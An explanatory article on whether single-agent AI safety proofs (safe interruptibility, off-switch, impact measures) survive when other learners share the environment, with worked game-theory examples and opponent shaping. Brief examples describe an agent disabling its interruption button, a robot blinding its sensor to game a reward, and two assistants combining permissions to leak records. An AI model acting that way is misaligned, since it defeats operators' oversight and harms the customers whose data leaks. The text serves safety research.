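# Single-agent safety guarantees in environments with other learners

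## Single-agent safety guarantees and environments that contain other learners

A single-agent safety guarantee is a proof that an AI agent built in a given way behaves safely, provided that stated assumptions hold. It may be a proof that the agent will not interfere with its off switch, that an operator's interruptions will not change what it learns, or that it will keep some measured harm below a limit during training. Researchers proved most of these results for one agent acting alone in a world whose rules stay the same. Many real environments also contain other learners, meaning agents, artificial or human, whose behaviour changes with experience. A trading program shares a market with other programs that adjust to its orders, and a delivery robot shares the pavement with people who learn that it always gives way. To the agent, the rules of the world then appear to shift. The agent may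 still be safe, but a proof that relied on fixed rules no longer applies as it stands.

### The one-agent model

The guarantees come mainly from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in that state. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its argument with a robot that cleans an office. The state would include the positions of the robot, the furniture and the dirt. The actions would be movements and uses of the mop, and the reward might be one point for every mess that disappears.

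A *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total from starting in that state and following the policy. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected discounted total from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. An agent that has the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

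Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, as a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor, a reward function, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. This definition assumes that the transition and reward functions are fixed, so the same action in the same state always has the same odds of each outcome. It also assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events.

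Proofs about learning rely on both. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and the step size α sets how far the entry moves. If the MDP is finite, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, then the table converges with probability 1 to the Q-values of the best policy. The proof assumes that those Q-values stay fixed during learning.

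### What the guarantees offer, and to whom

*Impact measures* are for a designer who cannot list everything the agent should leave alone. The cleaning robot may knock over a vase because the direct route is quicker and nobody thought to include vases in the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the reward a penalty for how far the actual state is from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. This gives the agent a reason to prefer methods that disturb little else.

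*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. If the robot is unsure how much the human wants the action and expects the human to decide rationally, it never does better by bypassing the human. The game has two players, but the human follows a fixed decision rule and does not learn.

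An operator who must sometimes take over from an agent in training needs the agent to be *safely interruptible*. Interruptions reduce the agent's reward, so it may learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the button that triggers them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it comes to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again, and proves that Q-learning in an MDP has this property under conditions on exploration.

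*Reward specification* is the task of writing a reward that leads the agent to do what the designer intended. If the designer rewards the cleaning robot for seeing no mess, the robot may disable its own vision. A guarantee here would mean that an agent that scores well on the written reward also does well on the intended goal.

*Safe exploration* protects an agent and its surroundings while the agent is still learning. A robot can experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as achieving high reward while satisfying safety constraints in both training and deployment. The usual model is a *constrained MDP*, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit. Some designers add a *shield*,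 a component that blocks any action that, according to a model, could lead to an unsafe state.

### Several agents in one environment

The standard model for more than one agent is the *Markov game*. All agents observe the state and choose their actions at the same time. Each agent has its own reward function, and both its reward and the next state depend on everyone's actions. The value of a state to one agent therefore depends on the policies of all of them. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one cannot define an agent's optimal policy without knowing the other agents' policies. This complicates any guarantee stated in terms of "the optimal policy".

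Game theory supplies two substitutes. A *best response* is the policy that does best for an agent, given the other agents' policies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others. Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has at least one equilibrium. It may have several, and agents that learn by trial and error do not in general reach any of them.

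An agent that shares its environment with others still faces an MDP if the others keep their policies fixed and act only on the present state. Averaging over their possible actions gives an ordinary transition function: the probability of moving to state s′ is the sum, over all combinations of their actions, of the probability of that combination multiplied by the probability that it leads, together with the agent's own action, to s′. The same averaging gives an ordinary reward function. Theorems about learning in an MDP therefore still apply, but a safety definition written without other agents in mind can still go wrong. For example, Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state has a reason to resist changes that other agents make.

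Once the others change their policies, the averaged rules change too. This change over time in the transition and reward rules that one agent faces is called *nonstationarity*. Suppose the office staff notice that the robot clears their desks and begin to leave their cups out. The same round of cleaning, from the same state, now leads to a dirtier office by the evening than it did in the first week. Separately, the others' memory can break the second assumption of the MDP. If the staff hide the mop for a week after the robot has soaked somebody's papers, what happens next depends on more than the present state of the office, unless the modeller includes the staff's memory of the incident in that state.

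### A worked example

Two agents each choose left or right, once per round. Agent 1 earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. The game has a single state and nothing carries over between rounds, so agent 1 only needs to consider its expected reward in each round. If agent 2 chooses left with probability p, agent 1 earns an average of 1 − p by choosing left and p by choosing right.

| Agent 2's probability of going left | Agent 1's expected reward for left | Agent 1's expected reward for right | Agent 1's best response |
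|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | left |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | right |

As p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, agent 1's expected reward for left falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The game has not changed, since different choices still give a reward of 1 and matching choices a reward of 0. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change even when the game and the agent's own policy do not.

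In the terminology of *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, the objective environment is static, and only the environment that agent 1 faces has changed.

Agent 2 may well have a reason to change its behavior. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 when the choices match. Agent 1 goes left because left has given it an average reward of 0.8. Agent 2 then gains by going left more often, so agent 1's habit ends up making left less rewarding for agent 1. In the only Nash equilibrium of this version, both agents choose left or right with equal probability and receive an average reward of 0.5. If agent 2 instead receives 1 when the choices differ, the two can settle on opposite sides. Neither then has a reason to change, and the nonstationarity disappears.

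How the shift appears to agent 1 depends on what it observes. In 1998, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier distinguished two kinds of learner. An *independent learner* observes only its own actions and keeps a Q-value for each, so in this game it has two, one for left and one for right. A *joint-action learner* observes everyone's actions and keeps a Q-value for each combination, so here it has four.

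For the independent learner, the entries themselves go out of date. Suppose it estimates the value of left as the average reward left has produced. This is equivalent to using a step size of 1/n on the nth try, which satisfies the step-size condition of the Q-learning convergence theorem. After 1,000 tries at p = 0.2, the estimate is near 0.8. If p then jumps to 0.8, left yields an average reward of 0.2, and the agent needs about another 1,000 tries of left before the estimate falls to 0.5. The shrinking step size that ensures convergence in an MDP makes the agent slow to adjust when another agent changes. A constant step size of 0.1 would bring the estimate down to 0.5 in about seven tries, but the estimate would keep fluctuating indefinitely, even against an opponent that never changes.

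The joint-action learner's four entries are 1 when the agents choose differently and 0 when they choose the same action, and these values stay correct throughout. It still has to estimate p to choose, which it can do by watching agent 2's recent moves. However, it must be able to see those moves, and its table grows very quickly as agents are added. With ten agents and five actions each, there are 9,765,625 joint actions (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), while an independent learner needs only five entries per state. The advantage also holds only partly in longer games, because a Q-value there includes future rewards, which depend on how the others will play later, so the joint entries can drift as well.

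In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) describe the general difficulty as a moving target and judge that most results for a single learner break down when several agents learn at once. Zhang and colleagues report that convergence can fail for independent learners outside a few special settings, although such learners often perform acceptably in practice. Acceptable performance does not restore a safety theorem whose proof depends on convergence.

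Agent 2 could also deliberately influence what agent 1 learns. If agent 2 earns 1 for a match and knows how agent 1 forms its estimates, it can go right for a while, giving up reward, until agent 1 has come to rely on left, and then switch to left to earn the reward for matching. Some safety guarantees already fail when the other agent has fixed habits. Others fail only if that agent learns, or only if it anticipates how the first agent will learn. A repair that works in one of these situations may not help in another.

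### Why the question matters now

Developers increasingly put AI agents to work in groups. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems were beginning to interact and adapt to one another, while developers still built and tested them in isolation. They considered groups of advanced agents relatively rare at the time, though some were already trading million-dollar assets. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) listed research tools, software engineering, data analytics and customer service among the uses of such groups. They found that good behaviour in a single agent did not reliably carry over to a team.

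In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, a 2026 talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Jaques noted that more than a billion people use large language models every week, and argued that safety training wrongly treats the user as a static environment when users are changing, best-responding agents. "Best-responding" is probably too strong for most users, who adapt slowly and often badly. But the assumption of a static environment fails if users adapt at all, and an imperfect learner can be harder to predict than a perfect one.

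Theory has lagged behind both developments. Kushwaha and colleagues describe safe reinforcement learning for one agent as relatively well studied and its multi-agent counterpart as a young area with many open problems. Anyone who has a single-agent guarantee today will therefore usually have to check for themselves whether it extends to their setting.

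## How to check whether a guarantee survives other learners

The check has four steps:

1. List what the proof assumes, including anything its definitions take for granted.
2. Say what the other agents are: fixed, drifting, best-responding, anticipating or worst-case.
3. Find the first assumption on the list that those agents break.
4. Decide whether the definition no longer applies, the theorem no longer covers the case, or the promised behaviour actually fails.

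An MDP assumes that the rules are fixed and that what happens next doesn't depend on earlier events. Many proofs also assume that the agent sees the whole state, that it can return to every state as often as it needs to, or that somebody can restart the process from the same point. Later assumptions often rest on earlier ones, so it helps to find the first one that fails. For example, if a proof needs the agent's Q-values to converge and they don't because the rules keep changing, a repair has to start with the rules.

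The outcomes in step 4 are easy to confuse. For example, Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility relies on the agent learning an optimal policy. El Mhamdi and colleagues judged it unsuitable for groups of learners, because most multi-agent algorithms are not guaranteed to reach optimal behaviour, and wrote a different one. Without a suitable definition, it is unclear what it means for a group to be safely interruptible. In other cases the definition still makes sense but a premise of the theorem is false. The agent may then still behave well, for reasons the proof does not cover. Showing that the promised behaviour fails requires a counterexample, a setting with other agents in which the agent does what the guarantee ruled out. Without a counterexample or a new proof, it is unknown whether the behaviour holds, and a designer should not rely on the guarantee.

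### Kinds of other agent

| Other agents | What they do | Effect on the rules the agent faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Follow one policy throughout | None, if the policy depends only on the present state |
| Drifting | Change gradually, for reasons unrelated to the agent | The rules move by an amount that one can bound |
| Best-responding | Switch to whatever does best against the agent's current policy | The rules depend on the agent's own policy |
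| Anticipating | Act so as to influence what the agent will learn | The rules depend on how the agent learns |
| Worst-case | May follow any policy open to them | No restriction beyond what the others are physically able to do |

A guarantee that holds against worst-case agents also holds against all the others in the table, because the proof covers every policy they could follow. Such a guarantee often severely limits what the agent can do. For example, a delivery robot that must avoid collisions whatever pedestrians do may be unable to leave the depot.

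A small change in one agent's policy can completely reverse the policy of an agent that best-responds to it, so it is a mistake to treat best-responding agents as a mild form of drift. In the left-right game, suppose agent 2 earns 1 for matching agent 1. If agent 1 goes left with probability 0.49, agent 2 does best by always going right. If agent 1 raises that probability to 0.51, agent 2 does best by always going left.

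### How much a small shift can cost

For drifting agents, one can calculate how much is at stake. Let b stand for the actions of all the other agents together, and let μ(b | s) be the probability that they choose b in state s. While μ stays fixed, the averaged transition rule that the agent faces is

P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

The same averaging gives the expected cost of each action. Safety costs usually depend on the other learners. For example, *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) addresses a problem in which each safety constraint may involve the states of several agents.

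The size of a shift in μ is its *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new policies give to any set of actions. If agent 2 switches from going left with probability 0.2 to going left with probability 0.8, the total variation is 0.6. Suppose the others change from μ to μ′, with a total variation of at most d in every state, while the agent keeps its own policy. If each step costs between 0 and 1, how much can the agent's expected discounted cost change?

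Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s under μ, and V′(s) the same under μ′. Define

Q(s, a, b) = c(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)

This is the cost of a step in which the agent does a and the others do b, plus the discounted cost that follows if the others keep to μ. No discounted total can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so Q lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Replacing μ with μ′ for the current step changes the expected value of Q by at most d/(1 − γ). Replacing it for all later steps changes the total by at most γD, where D is the largest gap between V and V′ in any state. Therefore

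D ≤ d/(1 − γ) + γD, which gives D ≤ d/(1 − γ)²

With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the cost can change by at most 1 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100, which is also the largest possible change, so it rules nothing out. The same is true whenever d is at least 1 − γ.

The bound is somewhat loose, but a small shift in what the others do can still raise the expected cost a lot. Suppose a robot incurs no cost until somebody locks it in a storeroom, and a cost of 1 at every step from then on. The staff never used to lock it in, but now they do so with probability d = 0.01 at each step. The robot's expected cost rises from 0 to d/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − d))), which is 0.92 for γ = 0.9 and about 50 for γ = 0.99. No shift of the same size can raise the expected cost more, because a run under μ can be paired with a run under μ′ so that the two stay identical until the others first choose differently.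 That happens with probability at most d per step, and afterwards the costs differ by at most 1 per step.

| Discount factor (d = 0.01) | Highest possible cost | Bound d/(1 − γ)² | True maximum change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Small shifts also add up. If ten other agents act independently and each shifts its policy by 0.001, their joint policy can shift by up to 0.01. A single agent whose policy shifts by 0.001 a week can also shift by up to 0.01 over ten weeks. A designer who relies on a cost limit would need enough slack to cover the total. The calculation holds the agent's own policy fixed, so it does not cover an agent that is itself still learning.

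### Why convergence proofs fail

When the agent is learning, its guarantee usually depends on convergence. The proof for Q-learning treats the algorithm as a noisy way of solving one fixed equation, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′). Applying the right-hand side to any two tables of Q-values shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was, so repeated application converges to a single solution. Each update uses a random sample of the right-hand side, and the shrinking step size averages out the errors. With another learner present, r and P are averages over that learner's policy, so the solution that the updates move toward changes as the policy changes.

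Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011), in *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian*, gave formal conditions under which an independent learner also loses the Markov property, the assumption that the present state is enough to predict what comes next. They used two concepts, *divergent learning paths* and the observability of the effects of others' actions. Suppose one robot meets another in a corridor. In one history, the second robot has recently done well by keeping left, and in another, by keeping right. The corridor looks the same in both, but the second robot will move differently because it has learned different things. If its move affects what the first robot experiences, the visible state no longer determines the probabilities of what happens next.

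In the terms of step 4, the theorem no longer covers the case. Independent learners may still converge, as two agents can when both earn a reward for choosing opposite sides. If they don't, nonstationarity may not be the cause. It is only one of five reasons that Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) identified for why such learners fail to coordinate, in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. Another is that a game may have several equally good equilibria, and the agents may not pick the same one. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, review simple learning rules designed for this setting, which each agent can run on its own in a Markov game.

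Instead of proving optimality, a designer might prove that the agents are safe at a Nash equilibrium, but this helps only if the agents reach one. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process *uncoupled* if each player adjusts its strategy using its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not the other players' payoffs. Learning among agents from different developers will usually be uncoupled, since one company rarely knows the reward function another used. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled process of the kind they studied converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have exactly one.

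One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each choose one of two sides. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each side with probability 0.5. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that player 3 is indifferent between the two sides only when player 1 chooses the first side with probability 0.52, the equilibrium moves to 0.52 for player 1 and stays at 0.5 for the others. A process that converges to equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's rule does not depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at rest at 0.52 in the original game, where the equilibrium is 0.5.

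Player 1's rule therefore does not pull player 1's probability back towards 0.5, and the same is true for the other two players. This means the matrix of derivatives that governs movement near the equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stable convergence, as Hart and Mas-Colell define it, requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

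The theorem is narrower than its title suggests, covering only smooth, deterministic processes in continuous time that depend only on the players' current strategies. Some uncoupled processes of this kind do converge in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled processes can also converge when players experiment randomly and have some memory. If a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, remembering the last two periods of play is enough to reach one.

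Uncoupled processes can also reach *correlated equilibrium*, which is looser than Nash equilibrium: players' choices may depend on a common signal, and no player gains by ignoring it. A safety property that holds in every correlated equilibrium would therefore be more useful to a designer than one that holds only in Nash equilibria. But this convergence typically concerns how often each combination of actions occurs in the long run, so a good deal of harm can still occur along the way.

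### The reply that nothing breaks

There is a strong argument that all of this is a modelling error, because the modeller left something out of the state and the rules never changed. If the full state consists of the visible situation and everything the other agents have learned (their Q-tables, memories and step sizes), then the probabilities of the next full state are fixed given the current one and the agent's action. This is because a learning algorithm is itself an unchanging rule for turning experience into behaviour. The same is true of an agent that is trying to manipulate what others learn.

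In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) combine the game with the other agents' policies and average over whatever the agent does not see. They call the result the agent's *subjective environment*. It is an ordinary single-agent environment in which the next observation may depend on the entire history, so any theorem that holds for all environments of that kind also holds for the subjective environment.

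The reply is mathematically correct, and useful because it shows that dealing with other learners does not require a new theory of probability or rational choice. But few safety theorems hold for environments that general. Most are about MDPs whose state the agent can see, so the reply works for them only if they still hold when much of the state is hidden.

The agent normally cannot look inside another learner, so it would have to infer what the other has learned from what the other does. Even a small Q-table with ten states and five actions, where each entry takes one of 1,000 values, has 10¹⁵⁰ possible settings.

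Other learners also make it harder to reset the environment. Experimenters often train an agent in episodes that start from the same point. In an office, they can put the mop back in the cupboard and the papers back on the desk, but the staff will remember earlier episodes. A party that controls all the software agents can reset them if it can restore their earlier versions, but it can't reset people or another company's agents.

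Losing repeated visits damages Q-learning most, because its convergence theorem depends on them. A full state that includes the other learner's experience may never recur, because experience accumulates. Each time the robot returns to the same corridor, its colleague may have learned something since the last visit. If the colleague has stopped trusting the robot, some states may be permanently unreachable.

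Leike and colleagues show that irreversibility can seriously interfere with learning, even for an ideal agent. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it considers possible. It updates those probabilities as it learns and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. If some of those environments contain traps, the agent may avoid a harmless action forever and so never discover that it is harmless.

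Their example is matching pennies, the competitive version of the left-right game played with coins. Agent 1 wins if the sides match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. Agent 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and agent 2 always plays heads, so agent 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Agent 2 could win every round by playing the opposite of agent 1's sequence, and agent 1 could win every round by always playing heads. Neither tries, because each began nearly certain that deviating from its routine would mean zero reward forever. The agents never reach an equilibrium, even though both reason perfectly from their beliefs and both beliefs allow for the truth.

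### Agents that model each other

The hidden-state reply raises a further problem if the agent is to learn about the others by Bayesian reasoning. Its candidate environments must include the true one, which contains other agents who may be reasoning about the agent in turn. Simulating them does not work in general. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that simulation fails when two programs each need the other's output.

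In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. They called this condition a *grain of truth*. They showed that if all the players also act optimally on their beliefs, their play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the optimal strategies of players who believe that their opponents' strategies come from that same class.

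It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain their own optimal replies. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One small class consists of the strategies "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect for ever", one for each t, together with the version that never defects first. A player who believes that the opponent is using one of these does best by using one too. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, puts the optimal reply outside the class. Leike and colleagues note that this is typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it predicts.

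The solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs may consult the same oracle, which could lead to a contradiction. For example, a program could request a prediction of its own output and then produce the other number, so any definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. In this case it gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time. The class of strategies computable with such an oracle includes every ordinary computable strategy and the optimal strategies of Bayesian players who hold beliefs over the class.

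Within this class, Leike and colleagues prove convergence for agents that use *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent picks a candidate environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that candidate were true, and then picks again. In any computable multi-agent environment, even one whose rules the agents do not know, the probability that each agent is playing within ε of a best response tends to 1.

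In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, had not correctly stated or fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the missing proof for Bayesian players in known repeated games and extend the construction beyond two actions. They also drop the condition that every player must know the others to be Bayesian, which the 2016 paper had treated as necessary.

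So the regress is no reason to think learning among mutually modelling agents is impossible in principle. But the result is not a safety guarantee. It requires all the agents to share one oracle, which is only *limit-computable*. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close the guesses are.

The theorem's standard of success is also a problem, because it compares an agent's policy with the best the agent could do from its present position. An agent that has already caused an irreversible disaster meets this standard if it then does as well as it still can. Thompson sampling converges because it explores enough to learn about the whole class of environments, which can mean trying actions that a cautious Bayesian agent would avoid as possible traps. This is a serious drawback for an operator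 who mainly wants to prevent such actions.

### Failures that need no learning

Some guarantees fail as soon as there is a second agent, even if neither agent learns. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with a very small example. The model consists of a set of capabilities and a list of rules by which an agent with certain capabilities can obtain another. The example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and a single rule that whoever has both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f. Neither an agent with only u₁ nor an agent with only u₂ can ever reach f alone, but the two can reach it together.

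For example, one office assistant program might be able to read customer records but not contact anyone outside the company, while another can email anyone but cannot open the records. An auditor who examined each program alone would correctly conclude that it could not leak the records. But if the programs can pass each other files, together they can leak the records. Each program's own guarantee is still true, but the two guarantees don't imply that the pair is safe.

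The failure depends on a rule that needs two things at once. If every rule had a single prerequisite, the pair could reach only what one member or the other could already reach alone. Spera found rules with joint prerequisites in 42.6 per cent of recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks. That figure measures how common such rules are, but it is little evidence of how often they lead to harm. Spera also concedes that the phenomenon is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how people combine harmless permissions into harmful ones.

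The fix is to check the combined set of capabilities. This is fast, since the running time grows in proportion to the size of the list of rules. However, the check will miss any combination that nobody thought to list.

Slowing the other agents' learning, or predicting it better, would not help the two office programs, so it is worth finding out early whether a failure depends on learning. With software agents, a tester can stop the others from updating and run the system again. If the guarantee still fails, the presence of the others is enough to cause the failure. If it holds while they are frozen but fails once they resume learning, their learning is necessary for the failure. To find out whether they must also anticipate the agent's learning, the tester can compare agents that model its updates with agents that only adapt to its current behaviour.

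The tester should freeze the agent's existing partners. Bringing in unfamiliar partners that do not adapt is a different experiment, and it can fail for a different reason. In a case study of cooperative agents, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports that agents that had adapted to each other during training could come to rely on brittle conventions, which broke down with partners that did not adapt. The same models learned sounder policies based on what they observed when the task required it.

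## Learners that steer how others learn

In the left-right game, agent 2 could give up reward until agent 1 came to rely on left, and then exploit that habit. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*, which means choosing behaviour to influence what another agent learns. The "opponent" may be a partner with partly shared interests.

### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first algorithm of this kind for multi-agent reinforcement learning, known as LOLA. Its starting point is the *naive learner*, which treats everyone else as fixed. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that determine two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected discounted rewards, each of which depends on both sets of parameters. If agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, it moves in the direction that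 raises V₂ fastest:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Agent 1, the LOLA agent, assumes that agent 2 is about to take this step, and maximises the value it will have afterwards:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The right-hand side is a first-order expansion, which is accurate for small steps. Its last term is the value to agent 1 of agent 2's coming step. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, agent 1 can alter that step by altering its own policy. Differentiating through the step gives LOLA's update, where δ is agent 1's own step size:

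θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

A naive learner would use only the first correction, δ ∇₁V₁. The second multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in θ₂ by how strongly a change in θ₁ pushes agent 2 to make it. (Foerster and colleagues leave out one further term, which comes from the dependence of ∇₂V₁ on θ₁.)

For example, suppose agent 1 chooses a number x and agent 2 a number y. Agent 1's payoff is y − x²/2 and agent 2's is xy − y²/2. We can think of x as the help agent 1 gives, which lowers its own payoff by x²/2, and of y as the help it gets back. Agent 2 does best by setting y = x, whatever x is.

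If both agents learn naively, agent 1 follows the gradient −x and agent 2 follows x − y, so x, y and both payoffs go to 0. Predicting agent 2's next move would not help agent 1, because agent 1's gradient does not depend on y.

If agent 1 uses LOLA with an assumed step size of h, it predicts that agent 2 will move by h(x − y). Each unit of y adds 1 to agent 1's payoff, so the shaping term equals h and agent 1 follows −x + h instead. Agent 1 converges to x = h, and agent 2, still learning naively, converges to y = h. Agent 1 then earns h − h²/2 and agent 2 earns h²/2.

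| Assumed step size h | Final x and y | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive learning) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 |

Agent 1 has to accept a loss before it gains. If both agents start from 0 with step sizes of 0.5, its payoff drops to −0.03 after one update, then rises to 0.05 and 0.15 over the next two. If it committed to a fixed x and waited for agent 2 to respond fully, it could get at most 0.5, at x = 1. An agent that greatly overestimates how fast the other learns gives too much and can end up worse off than a naive learner.

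The only Nash equilibrium of this game is x = y = 0. Shaping leads to x = y = 0.5, where agent 1 would gain by dropping x to 0 if y stayed fixed. A proof that the agents are safe at equilibrium therefore does not cover the point they reach. *COLA* (2022), which introduced one of LOLA's successors, describes the general problem that LOLA's correction can be nonzero at a stable resting point of ordinary learning, so the agent moves away from it.

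### Cooperation, and a collision

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A player who defects alone loses nothing, and the other loses 3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 of constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for the naive pairs.

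When a LOLA agent played against a naive learner, it scored −1.28 and the naive learner scored −1.54, which was better than the −1.99 the naive learner would have got against another naive learner. In both this game and the x-y example, the agent being shaped ended up better off.

Those agents knew each other's exact parameters and payoffs, and LOLA did less well with less information. In the Coin Game, two agents on a grid earn a point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60 per cent of the time when they had to infer each other's policies from behaviour.

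LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) paired two of them in Chicken, a game in which each driver either swerves or goes straight. If only one driver swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1. If they crash, each scores −100. LOLA tended to go straight after its first update, which pushes most learners into swerving. It scored 0.94 against a naive learner but −85.96 against a copy of itself, because both went straight. Testing the agent only against naive learners would not have revealed this failure.

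### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that shaping can also exploit the agent being shaped. They used different payoffs, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. They showed that one player can force the amount it gains above 1 to be a fixed multiple of the amount the other gains above 1. For a multiple of 3, the extorter only needs to remember the last round and cooperate with the probabilities in the second column.

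| Last round | Extorter's probability of cooperating next | Change from its last move (1 if it cooperated, 0 if not) | Extorter's gain above 1, minus 3 × the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the other cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the third column equals the fourth divided by 26. The third column must average zero over a long game, because the extorter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The fourth column must then average zero too, so the extorter's gain is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does.

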